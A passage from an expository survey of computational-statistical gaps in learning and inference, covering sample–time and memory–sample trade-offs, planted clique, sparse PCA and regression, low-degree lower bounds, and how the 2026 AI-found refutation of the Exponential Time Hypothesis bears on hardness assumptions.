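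When m is about log n, 2^m is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-time learner would put SAT, and with it every problem in NP, in RP. When m is close to n, guessing the labels takes about as long as guessing the assignment, so the argument proves nothing. Like all the hardness results here, this one concerns how running time grows with n. A fast learner that needed 93 examples would have to be run about 10^28 times, which is far from practical even though the number of runs does not depend on n.

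Blanc and colleagues state the theorem for any reasonable function p(n) ≥ n, such as a polynomial, by replacing SAT with problems whose solutions are p(n) bits long. For each p there is a class with three properties:

- It has VC dimension 1, and a constant number of examples is enough for a learner that takes 2^(O(p(n))) steps.
- Suppose that some problem whose solutions can be checked in p(n) steps has no randomised algorithm that solves it in t(n) steps. Then any learner that uses about log t(n) examples must take at least (t(n)/p(n))^c steps, for some constant c > 0.
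- With about p(n) examples, a learner can succeed in about p(n) steps.

The constant numbers of examples and the lower bound apply at a fixed accuracy.

### What the satisfiability result assumes

If RP ≠ NP, the case p(n) = n gives a class that a slow learner can learn from a constant number of examples and a fast learner can learn from about n, but that no polynomial-time learner can learn from about log n. Pitt and Valiant's observation about ERM applies to every class whose rules a fast algorithm could list if it could solve NP problems instantly. If RP = NP, each such class is learnable in polynomial time from a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. Blanc and colleagues proved the converse, since their class is of this kind and log n eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its VC dimension. Therefore, RP = NP exactly when fast learners can match the optimal number of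 examples, up to a constant factor, for all such classes.

The version that assumes only RP ≠ NP leaves a gap between log n and n. The gap closes under a stronger assumption, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve 3-SAT. In that case, there is a constant δ > 0 such that no learner with δn examples can finish in 2^(δn) steps.

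The proof also depends on the limit on the number of examples. In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that if any of the standard ways of deriving the hardness of improper learning from NP-hardness worked for learners with no limit on their examples, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a series of increasingly powerful complexity classes built on top of NP, and most researchers believe it does not collapse. The reduction from SAT avoids this barrier because it only has to guess a few labels.

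The proof uses a special distribution that draws only cases containing φ, but a lower bound also holds for a modified class when all cases are equally likely. In that class, the label depends on the position i but not on the formula in the case, so every case is equally informative. However, the examples no longer reveal the formula. The VC dimension can rise to n, and a large gap then requires stronger assumptions about problems with solutions much longer than n.

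The rules are strange but not complicated. A decision tree of size proportional to n can compute each of them by first comparing the formula with φ and then looking up one bit. But nobody would set out to learn this class in practice. Daniely and colleagues had already objected in 2013 that the cryptographic examples were too artificial to be of much practical interest. Halfspaces on sparse data are a more natural example, but the result for them depends on a stronger kind of assumption. Blanc and colleagues suggest looking for a similar proof for ordinary decision lists, where researchers have long suspected a trade-off.

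### Memory instead of time

A trade-off between examples and memory can be proved without any assumption. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) considered parity functions with correct labels. The examples arrive one at a time, and the learner can return to an earlier one only if it has stored it.

Gaussian elimination needs about n examples and about n² bits of memory. A more careful version needs only about n²/4 bits. After k steps it holds k equations, arranged so that their first k columns have a fixed form that it doesn't need to store. The remaining columns take k(n − k) bits, which reaches its maximum of n²/4 when k = n/2. A learner can instead test all 2^n possible secrets one after another with little more than n bits, but this requires exponentially many examples.

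Raz proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. For n = 10,000 attributes, this threshold is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, although a single example takes up only about 10,000 bits. The theorem holds however much the learner computes between examples.

The proof is possible because any data the learner stores counts towards its memory. In the usual model of computation, an algorithm can reread its input at any time and the input does not count towards its memory. Raz points out that nobody can prove even a quadratic lower bound on running time in that model, no matter how little memory the algorithm has.

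The main idea is another union bound, this time over memory states. Suppose that the memory always holds a set of equations about the secret, and fix a target state that holds n/5 independent equations. The learner gets closer to this state only when a random example falls in the space spanned by its current equations together with those of the target. Until the learner first holds n/5 independent equations, this space has dimension at most 2n/5, so each example falls in it with probability at most 2^(−3n/5). This has to happen n/5 times, so the probability of reaching the target is roughly 2^(−3n²/25), ignoring a smaller factor for the choice of when these examples arrive. A learner with far fewer than 2^(3n²/25) states will therefore almost certainly never reach a state that holds n/5 independent equations. Gaussian elimination succeeds because it has enough states to store whichever equations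 arrive.

In general, a learner's memory need not correspond to a set of equations. Most of the proof consists of simulating any learner with one whose memory nearly corresponds to such a set. The simulation multiplies the number of states by 2^(cn²), for a constant c, but the argument still works if the original memory is small enough.

Later work extended the theorem. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) notes that the bound still holds if the secret subset is small, and studies low-degree polynomials instead of parities. The proof is harder if the learner can go through the same examples twice. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), Garg, Raz and Tal showed that a two-pass learner with much less than n^1.5 bits of memory needs at least 2^(Ω(√n)) examples.

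Regression without noise is a version of the same problem with real numbers. The secret is a list of d numbers, each example is a random list of d numbers with a Gaussian distribution, and the label is exactly the sum of their products with the secret. With d = 1,000, solving the equations takes 1,000 examples and requires storing about a million numbers. A learner can instead store only its current guess and, for each new example, change the guess by the smallest amount that makes it fit the example. Each step reduces the expected squared error by a factor of 1 − 1/d. Reducing the error to a millionth of its initial size takes about 27,600 examples, but only about a thousand stored numbers. It was an open question how many of those additional examples a learner with little memory needs. An earlier lower bound, for a closely related problem with tiny noise, showed that a learner with at most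 d²/4 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows at least like d · log log(1/ε), where ε is the final error, while the simple method uses about d · log(1/ε).

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a manuscript by an internal OpenAI model, part of a large release in October 2026, with memory–sample lower bounds for noiseless Gaussian regression. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of the proofs came with computer-checkable versions in the language Lean and that more would follow. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, along with three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs. According to the repository, "some of the unformalized results could have issues", so inclusion in the collection does not by itself establish the regression bound. Raz's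 theorem is better established, since other researchers have also proved the parity bound by different methods.

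## Finding hidden structure in noisy data

Many statistical problems have no labels to predict. A geneticist may want to know whether a few of 10,000 genes vary together, and which ones, when most of the variation in the data is noise. Deciding whether there is any structure is called detection, and finding it is called estimation or recovery. Computational-statistical gaps in these problems often have sharp thresholds. Maleki and colleagues distinguish three ranges of signal strength. No amount of computing can find a very weak signal, and a strong one is easy to find. In the hard range between, exhaustive search succeeds but no known polynomial-time algorithm does. *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference*, by Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues, reports that researchers conjecture that dozens of important estimation problems have such a range.

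### A clique in a random graph

A *clique* is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, like the 300 mutual friends in Fortnow's Facebook example. In the *planted clique* problem, someone draws a graph on n vertices by tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether an edge joins them. They may then choose k vertices at random and add all the missing edges between them. The task is to tell whether a clique was planted, or to find it.

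Random graphs also contain cliques by chance. A given set of k vertices has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so it forms a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). There are fewer than n^k such sets, so the expected number of chance cliques becomes tiny once k passes about 2·log₂(n). For a million vertices this threshold is about 40, and the expected number of chance cliques of that size is about 2 × 10^(−43). A clique with 40 vertices is therefore almost certainly the planted one, and an exhaustive search can find it.

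Even if the planted clique is larger, the search only needs to try small sets. It takes every set of about 2·log₂(n) vertices and checks whether the set and its common neighbours together form a clique of size k. If the set lies inside the planted clique, they almost certainly do, because an outside vertex is joined to every member of the set with probability only 1/n². The search takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which is called *quasi-polynomial* because it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. It is still infeasible for a million vertices, which have about 10^192 sets of 40. But it makes planted clique unlikely to be NP-hard, because if it were, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The hardness of planted clique therefore has to be assumed as a separate conjecture.

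### Why fast methods need about √n vertices

The simplest fast method counts each vertex's neighbours. In a random graph with a million vertices, a typical vertex has 500,000 neighbours, give or take 500. A planted clique of k vertices gives each member about k/2 extra neighbours, so a clique of 1,000 adds 500, which is within the normal variation. The members reliably have the most neighbours only if the clique has at least roughly 9,000 vertices. In a graph with n vertices, the required size is a constant times √(n log n).

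The *spectral method* combines the evidence from all pairs. It represents the graph as a matrix A, with A_ij = 1 if an edge joins vertices i and j, −1 if none does, and 0 on the diagonal. It then chooses a weight v_i for each vertex i, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, to maximize a score equal to the sum of A_ij · v_i · v_j over all i and j. The highest score is the largest eigenvalue of A, and standard algorithms find it and the best weights in about n³ steps.

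Weights of 1/√k for the clique members and 0 for all other vertices have a score of k − 1. Without a clique, any weights fixed in advance typically score between −3 and 3. But the algorithm chooses its weights after seeing the graph, and the best ones score about 2√n by fitting the noise. This highest score is the largest eigenvalue. Random matrix theory shows that with a clique of size k, the largest eigenvalue is about k + n/k if k is above √n, but stays at about 2√n if k is below √n. In a graph with a million vertices, a clique of 2,000 raises it from about 2,000 to 2,500. A clique of 500 leaves it at about 2,000, and the best weights then contain almost no information about the members.

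Exhaustive search has less noise to overcome because it compares only weights that correspond to sets of vertices. Allowing all weights makes the search fast but requires a stronger signal, much as a larger hypothesis class can reduce the running time of learning but require more examples.

The exact threshold depends on the method. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that a message-passing algorithm from 2015 finds cliques of about 0.61√n vertices in about n² · log n steps. Guessing a few members first lets it find smaller cliques. Suppose that a graph with a million vertices hides a clique of 303, and the algorithm guesses two members correctly. The two have about 250,000 common neighbours, including the rest of the clique, and message passing can find a clique of about 303 in a graph of that size. A random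 pair lies in the clique about once in 11 million tries. For a clique of size k, each additional guessed member reduces the size the algorithm can find by a factor of √2 and multiplies the number of tries by n/k. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n. For cliques of size n^0.49, however, the number of guessed members has to grow with log n, which makes the running time quasi-polynomial again.

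Kunisky and Mao improved this trade-off by counting small patterns of edges. One of their algorithms finds cliques larger than 0.332√n in about the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. A few weeks later, an OpenAI result listed in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reduced the time for matrix multiplication to n^(2.25+ε). For a million vertices, the clique algorithm would then find a clique of about 332 vertices in about 3 × 10^13 steps, ignoring constants.

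These improvements change only the constant in front of √n. The *planted clique conjecture* is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find planted cliques of size n^(1/2−α), for any α > 0. Lower bounds for several restricted families of algorithms support it. None of the theoretical computer science titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* mentions the problem.

### Versions of the conjecture

Different papers assume different versions of the conjecture. Some concern finding the clique and others only detecting it, and they differ in how often an algorithm has to succeed. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that eleven versions are either all true or all false. For example, if a fast algorithm could find cliques of size n^(1/2−α) half the time, another fast algorithm could find cliques, possibly somewhat larger but still far below √n, with an exponentially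 small chance of failure.

One of the eleven is the worst-case statement that every fast algorithm fails on some graphs that contain a large clique but are otherwise nearly incompressible. A graph is nearly incompressible if no program much shorter than the graph's own description can print it. Approximating the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, and according to Hirahara and Shimizu, the only essential difference between the two problems is the promise of incompressibility. This brings the conjecture closer to P ≠ NP, but nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP.

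Their theorem also shows how well a fast algorithm can detect cliques of fewer than √n vertices. Counting the edges gives an advantage of about k²/n over guessing, which is 1% for a clique of 100 among a million vertices. If the conjecture holds, no fast algorithm can improve on this by a factor of n^γ, for any γ > 0, when the clique's size varies slightly at random. An earlier paper had assumed that no fast algorithm could have an advantage above 1/n. That assumption is false because edge counting does better, and Hirahara and Shimizu explain how to repair the paper's results.

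Real networks are not random graphs, so it matters whether the fast algorithms depend on the randomness. In the *semirandom* version, the edges between the clique and the other vertices are still random, but an adversary chooses all the edges among the other vertices. The adversary can build dense groups there, so the largest eigenvalue may reflect those groups instead of the clique. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of at least √(n log n) vertices, where the best earlier bound was √n · (log n)². With natural logarithms and a million vertices, that lowers the required clique size from about 191,000 to about 3,700. The fast threshold therefore stays near √n even when the edges among the other vertices are not random, apart from a logarithmic factor that may be unavoidable.

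### From a graph to sparse principal component analysis

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. In sparse PCA, only k of the p measurements contribute to that direction, as when 100 of 10,000 genes vary together. In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) studied the detection problem, which is to decide whether the data have variance 1 in every direction or variance 1 + θ along some direction with at most k non-zero entries.

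With unlimited computing, about k · log(p)/θ² samples are enough. The test calculates the largest variance along any direction that uses only k of the p measurements, but for k = 100 and p = 10,000 there are about 10^242 ways to choose them. A polynomial-time test replaces this search with a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, and needs about k² · log(p)/θ² samples. For the same k and p, with θ = 1, the two formulas give 921 and 92,103 samples, leaving out the theorems' constants of 225 and 529. The semidefinite program would still take about 9 × 10^16 steps, or about three years at a billion steps per second.

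For these numbers, a simpler method, ordinary PCA, works better. It ignores sparsity and needs about p/θ² samples, here 10,000, which is also k² because k happens to equal √p. The gap is therefore between about 900 and 10,000 samples. Berthet and Rigollet limit their results to k ≤ p^0.49, about 91 here, which is roughly the range where knowing that the direction is sparse helps a fast method.

To show that no fast test can do much better, they turn a graph into a data set. A simplified version with a graph of 20,000 vertices, which may contain a planted clique of 200, works like this:

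1. Divide the vertices at random into 10,000 "samples" and 10,000 "measurements", and ignore the edges within each half.
2. Make a table with a column for each sample and a row for each measurement. Enter 1 if an edge joins the two vertices and −1 if not.
3. For each column, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse all its signs.

Without a clique, every entry is a separate coin flip, and the variance is 1 in every direction. With a clique, about 100 of its members are samples and about 100 are measurements. In the columns of the clique samples, the 100 clique measurements all have the same sign. The sum of those measurements, each weighted by 1/10, is 10 or −10 in a clique column, so its square is 100. In the other columns, the square averages 1. Since 1% of the columns are clique columns, the variance along this direction is 1.99, and θ is about 1. The coin flips in step 3 keep the average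 of each measurement at zero, so the clique affects only how the measurements vary together.

A fast test for this sparse direction therefore also detects the clique. The sizes match too, because 10,000 samples is k², and a clique of 200 is slightly larger than √20,000, or about 141. More generally, a clique near the √n threshold becomes a signal θ of about k divided by the square root of the number of samples, which is roughly the weakest signal that known fast tests can detect. A fast test for signals weaker by some power of k would detect cliques well below √n and refute the conjecture. The full proof adds rows of pure noise and uses only a small fraction of the vertices as samples, which makes the columns nearly independent.

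A reduction like this is harder to design than the one from graph colouring to three-term formulas. The colouring reduction could produce any set of labelled strings, but this one must produce a table that looks like typical random data whether or not there is a clique. Bresler and colleagues write that the field is still far from having reductions between most pairs of hard inference problems.

Berthet and Rigollet's early lower bound applies only to tests that must work for a broad family of distributions. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) credits Gao, Ma and Zhou with the first such bound for exactly Gaussian noise, in 2017. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) uses *biclustering*, the search for a block of raised entries in a noisy matrix, as an intermediate problem, but its bounds for sparse PCA are not tight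 when k is far below √n.

Some newer hardness claims do not rely on a reduction from planted clique. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments can be computationally hard, assuming that a certain sparse recovery problem is hard. Zhou, Li and colleagues do not claim that this assumption follows directly from existing reductions, so their theorem is weaker evidence than a reduction from planted clique would be.

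### Sparse linear regression

In *sparse linear regression*, each label is a weighted sum of p measurements plus noise, and only k of the weights are non-zero. Trying every set of k measurements gives an average squared prediction error of about σ² · k · log(p)/n, where n is the number of samples and σ² is the variance of the noise. This holds for any table of measurements.

The usual fast method is the *Lasso*, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Its standard guarantee is worse by a factor of 1/γ², where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well conditioned the table is. γ is near 0 if some combination of a few measurements almost cancels out. If two columns are identical, for example, the learner cannot tell which one matters. But either column predicts equally well, so it is not obvious that bad conditioning should make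 prediction harder.

In *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014) proved that for some tables, every fast method with a k-sparse output incurs nearly all of this penalty. When γ = 0.02, the penalty is a factor of 2,500. Their proof assumes that polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all problems in NP, even with a short hint that depends only on the length of the input. This is a worst-case assumption, so the result does not depend on the planted clique conjecture or any other conjecture about typical instances.

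The lower bound applies only to algorithms with k-sparse outputs. Ordinary least squares, which can use all p measurements, has an error of at most about σ² · p/n however badly conditioned the table is, and this is less than the lower bound when γ is small enough. As with three-term formulas, a result about proper learners does not determine what improper ones can do.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Buhai, Ding and Tiegel, 2024) covers improper learners with a reduction from a version of sparse PCA in which the hidden direction has unusually low variance. In the extreme case the variance is zero, so one column is an exact weighted sum of a few others, and a good regression method can predict it. In pure noise, no column helps to predict another. Assuming that this version of sparse PCA is hard, a fast learner needs roughly k² samples, or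 p if that is smaller. For p = 10,000 and k = 20, ignoring constants, about 124 samples are enough in principle and the lower bound is about 400, but fast methods that work for every table need about 10,000. A stronger lower bound would require a different construction, because the Lasso solves these instances with about k² · log(p) samples.

In *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025) found that the large gap disappears if the k relevant measurements are chosen at random. For almost any table, however badly conditioned, their polynomial-time algorithm needs a number of samples that grows like k⁴ · log(p), up to a very slowly growing factor for the conditioning. The algorithm first changes the coordinates so that all the weights are small except for a small known set, a case the Lasso handles well. For p = 10,000, the new bound exceeds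 p once k reaches 6, so at that scale it offers no advantage over least squares. But the result narrows the search for hard instances, because the relevant measurements in any such instance must depend on the table in an unfavourable way. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that researchers have not even agreed on a candidate for a hard instance when the measurements themselves are random.

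## How firm the claims of hardness are

Nearly every lower bound on a learner's running time depends on an unproved assumption, and at least two assumptions used to support such bounds have turned out to be false. One was refuted in 2015, a year after it was published. Another, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

The weakest assumption in common use is RP ≠ NP. It implies that many proper learning problems are hard, including learning three-term DNF formulas, and it supports the satisfiability-based trade-off for learners with about log n examples. In late November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would not by itself establish these results, because RP could still equal NP if coin flips were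 more powerful than most researchers believe. The standard reductions also still could not prove hardness for improper learners with unlimited examples, because of the barrier that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found.

The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption. It implies RP ≠ NP, because anyone who could solve NP problems quickly could also quickly find an input that produces a given output. Nobody has proved the converse. NP problems might be hard only on instances that nobody knows how to generate, in which case secure encryption could be impossible even though RP ≠ NP. The assumption that a particular problem, such as factoring or LWE, is hard is stronger still, since that problem could turn out to be easy even if other one-way functions exist.

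No one has shown that Feige's conjecture about random formulas or the planted clique conjecture follows from any of these. The evidence for them is that many people have looked for fast algorithms without success, and that certain families of algorithms provably fail.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a worst-case assumption about satisfiability, one of the most studied problems in computer science, while the planted clique conjecture is an average-case assumption about random graphs. Neither has been proven or refuted.

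### Why statistical queries fail on parity functions

Lower bounds for a restricted family of algorithms need no unproven assumptions. For example, a short counting argument proves the lower bound for statistical query (SQ) algorithms that learn parity functions.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm picks a tolerance τ and a function q that maps a case x and its label y to a number between −1 and 1. It receives some number within τ of the average of q. If the labels are 1 and −1, q is the sum of a term that depends only on x and a term g(x) · y. When the attributes are coin flips, the average of the first term is the same for every secret parity function, and the average of g(x) · y is the correlation between g and the secret function.

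Different parity functions are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all 2^n of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parity functions can therefore have a correlation above τ with g. Suppose the algorithm always receives the answer that corresponds to zero correlation. This answer is within the tolerance for all but at most 1/τ² parity functions, so each query rules out at most that many secrets.

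With 100 attributes and τ = 0.001, about the accuracy of an average over a million examples, each query rules out at most a million of the 2^100 possible secrets, so the algorithm needs about 10^24 queries. It also cannot predict well without identifying the secret, because a rule that does noticeably better than guessing is correlated with only a few parity functions.

Gaussian elimination nevertheless finds the secret from about 110 examples. Blum and colleagues found a case in which a noise-tolerant method also beats the SQ bound. This weakens a common defence of the bound, which is that elimination cannot cope with wrong labels and any practical method should tolerate some noise. Suppose the secret subset is known to lie among the first k = log n · log log n attributes. SQ algorithms then need roughly 2^k queries, which is more than any polynomial in n. The noise-tolerant method, which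 adds examples in blocks, takes 2^(O(k/log k)) steps, which is polynomial in n, even if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

The bound can also be too pessimistic about estimation. Maleki and colleagues give the example of finding a hidden rank-one pattern in a noisy four-dimensional table with p entries along each side. SQ algorithms with polynomially many queries need about p³ samples if the table is symmetric and p⁴ if it is not, while a fast spectral method needs about p². For p = 100, that is about a million or a hundred million samples, compared with 10,000. The SQ model lets an adversary choose the error in each answer, up to about the size of ordinary sampling error. In real data, the errors in different entries mostly cancel when a spectral method combines them, but an adversary can choose errors that add up. Maleki and colleagues also say that attempts to repair the model seem designed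 after the fact to reproduce gaps people already believed in.

### Polynomials of low degree

A second family of algorithms computes a polynomial in the entries of the data and compares its value with a threshold. For planted clique, the number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of triangles has degree 3. The spectral method corresponds to degree about log n, because the sum of high powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial in the matrix entries, and the largest eigenvalue dominates that sum.

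The *advantage* of a polynomial f measures how well it detects a planted clique. To compute it, we shift and scale f so that, on random graphs, its average is 0 and its mean square is 1, then take its average on graphs with a planted clique. If the advantage is close to 0, planting a clique barely changes the average of f.

With no limit on the degree, the best choice for f comes from the *likelihood ratio*

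L(A) = (probability of the graph A with a planted clique) / (probability of A without one).

The best polynomial of degree at most D comes from the likelihood ratio after removing all terms of degree above D. The low-degree criterion is whether the advantage of this truncated ratio tends to 0 as n grows.

For planted clique one can work this out by hand. The entries A_ij are 1 or −1, so every polynomial in them is a weighted sum of products, with one product for each set of vertex pairs. On a random graph these products are uncorrelated and average 0. Now plant a clique by including each vertex with probability k/n. If a product involves v vertices and all of them are in the clique, the product equals 1. Otherwise it contains at least one entry that is still a coin flip, which makes its average 0. Its overall average is therefore (k/n)^v, and the square of the best advantage is

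Σ (k/n)^(2v),

where the sum runs over all non-empty sets of at most D pairs. A pattern with v vertices, such as a triangle, can appear in at most n^v places, so it contributes at most

n^v · (k/n)^(2v) = (k²/n)^v.

In a graph with a million vertices and a clique of 100, k²/n is 0.01. Single edges contribute at most 10^(−4), and triangles at most 10^(−6). For a clique of 2,000, k²/n is 4, so the upper bounds instead grow with the number of vertices in the pattern. The criterion therefore reproduces the threshold at √n without random matrix theory.

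If k is smaller than √n by a factor of some power of n, patterns with about log n edges each contribute little, and there are too few of them to make up for this. Exhaustive search needs a much higher degree, because a polynomial that checks whether 2 · log₂(n) vertices form a clique must involve every pair of them, which takes a degree of about 2 · (log₂ n)². This is consistent with the search's running time of n^(O(log n)).

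In 2018 Samuel Hopkins used such calculations to conjecture that if the advantage vanishes up to degree D, no noise-tolerant algorithm should succeed in much less than about n^D steps. He restricted the conjecture to data that are independent coin flips when nothing is planted, and to planted structures that do not depend on how the vertices are numbered. The conjecture makes hardness easy to predict, since researchers can do a calculation instead of searching for a reduction.

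### Algorithms that beat the low-degree prediction

Gaussian elimination again shows why the conjecture requires noise tolerance. Polynomials of degree 50 or lower cannot detect a parity function on 50 attributes, because the product of the label and those attributes has degree 51, yet Gaussian elimination finds the function efficiently when the labels have no noise.

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna, 2022) describes an exception that involves no arithmetic modulo 2. Each sample is a point in d dimensions. Its coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 along one hidden direction and Gaussian in all other directions. The low-degree criterion predicts that fast algorithms need about d² samples, or a million for d = 1,000, but a lattice-based method needs only d + 1, or 1,001.

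For any d + 1 points x_i in d dimensions, one can compute numbers λ_i, not all zero, with Σ λ_i x_i = 0. The coordinates s_i along the hidden direction, each 1 or −1, must satisfy the same relation, Σ λ_i s_i = 0. If the λ_i are known to enough digits, the signs s_i and their multiples are almost surely the only solutions in small whole numbers. The LLL algorithm, a polynomial-time method for finding short vectors in a lattice, then recovers the signs.

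The method also beats lower bounds for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of increasingly powerful convex optimisation methods, but it works only if the noise is exponentially small. It would recover the secret direction in Tiegel's hard halfspace problem if the layers had no thickness, so a hardness proof of that kind has to keep some noise in the data.

Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari (2025) then refuted the conjecture itself, even with its noise-tolerance requirement, in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They found a way to plant structure in a random graph that has vanishing advantage up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), where ε is the noise level. The conjecture implies that detecting this structure takes time nearly exponential in n, but their algorithm does it in n^(O(log n)) steps. It uses a technique for decoding error-correcting codes that can recover a polynomial even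 when most of the given values are wrong.

The algorithm in the counterexample still takes more than polynomial time, so the counterexample leaves open a weaker conjecture that rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The construction is also unlike planted clique or sparse PCA, and nobody has used it to solve either. Still, a low-degree calculation is now best read as a prediction about familiar methods, including spectral ones, and it gives little evidence about algebraic methods.

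Evidence from the shape of a cost function has a similar weakness. In some problems the low-cost solutions form separate clusters, and a search that improves its solution in small steps can't cross from one cluster to another. Maleki and colleagues note that some natural cost functions for planted clique have this *overlap gap property* even when the clique is large enough for fast algorithms to find. A different cost function avoids the property in that case.

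### An assumption that lasted a year

In *From Average Case Complexity to Improper Learning Complexity* (2014), Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived the hardness of learning DNF formulas, intersections of a slowly growing number of halfspaces, and single halfspaces with noisy labels from one broad assumption about random systems of constraints. Roughly, they assumed that such systems stay hard to prove unsatisfiable, even with many constraints, as long as no constraint can be violated by fixing only a few of its variables.

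Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015) showed in *How to refute a random CSP* that a different property matters, namely whether assignments satisfying a single constraint can be picked at random so that any t of the variables look like independent coin flips. If this is impossible for a given t of at least 2, a fast algorithm can refute random systems with somewhat more than n^(t/2) constraints. For example, if the constraint is that an odd number of three variables are true, any two of them can look independent, but together they determine the third, so t is 3 and refutation takes about n^1.5 constraints. Some types of constraint that should have been hard under the 2014 assumption turned out to be easy by this measure.

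Later proofs support the same conclusions without relying on the assumption that failed. Daniely's proof for noisy halfspaces uses equations modulo 2 with K variables each. Any K − 1 of these variables look independent, so the 2015 algorithm needs about n^(K/2) equations, and Daniely assumes hardness only for far fewer. Tiegel's proof is based on lattices and does not depend on random constraints.

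### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a 3-CNF formula is satisfiable. Exhaustive search takes 2^n steps for n variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618^n, or 2^(0.69n), steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, which would limit such improvements.

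AI models at two companies independently refuted ETH. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI announced its own model's proof on 26 October. Both algorithms are deterministic and count the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether any exist. Both companies formalised their results in Lean.

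In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for n variables and m clauses, as

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is enough to refute ETH. The bound in the Lean proof is slightly weaker, with (log log n)² in place of log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

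The saving appears extremely slowly as inputs grow. With base-2 logarithms and no constants, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables. With the actual constants, there is no saving on any input that a computer could store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm that attains the main bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The simpler algorithm in the main text does an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

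Better constants would not help much. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type Anthropic used can beat the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT instances with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

The refutation does not bring polynomial-time algorithms any closer either. Fortnow points out that subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, which the new algorithms do not approach. The refutation therefore does not affect lower bounds for learning that assume only that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, including those based on planted clique or Feige's conjecture. It threatens only the results that need an exponential lower bound for satisfiability.

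Many of these results can use an older assumption instead. The *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, 2026) is that, for every fixed ε between 0 and 1, no deterministic algorithm solves satisfiability in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps, where L is the length of the formula in bits. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because they divide the exponent by roughly √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Brunner, Demaine and Frei (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, trace the hypothesis to Stearns and Hunt in 1990 and show that the usual reductions still give lower bounds under it, though slightly weaker ones.

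### What survives of the satisfiability trade-off: a derivation

Blanc and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, before the refutation. The consequences below are derived from their general theorem, but the paper does not state them.

Let n be the length of the formula in bits. Suppose a learner for the satisfiability-based class uses m examples and T steps and reaches the required constant accuracy. By their theorem, a randomised algorithm that never gives a wrong "yes" can then solve satisfiability in about

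2^(Cm) · T · log T · poly(n)

steps, for some constant C. The factor 2^(Cm) comes from guessing the labels.

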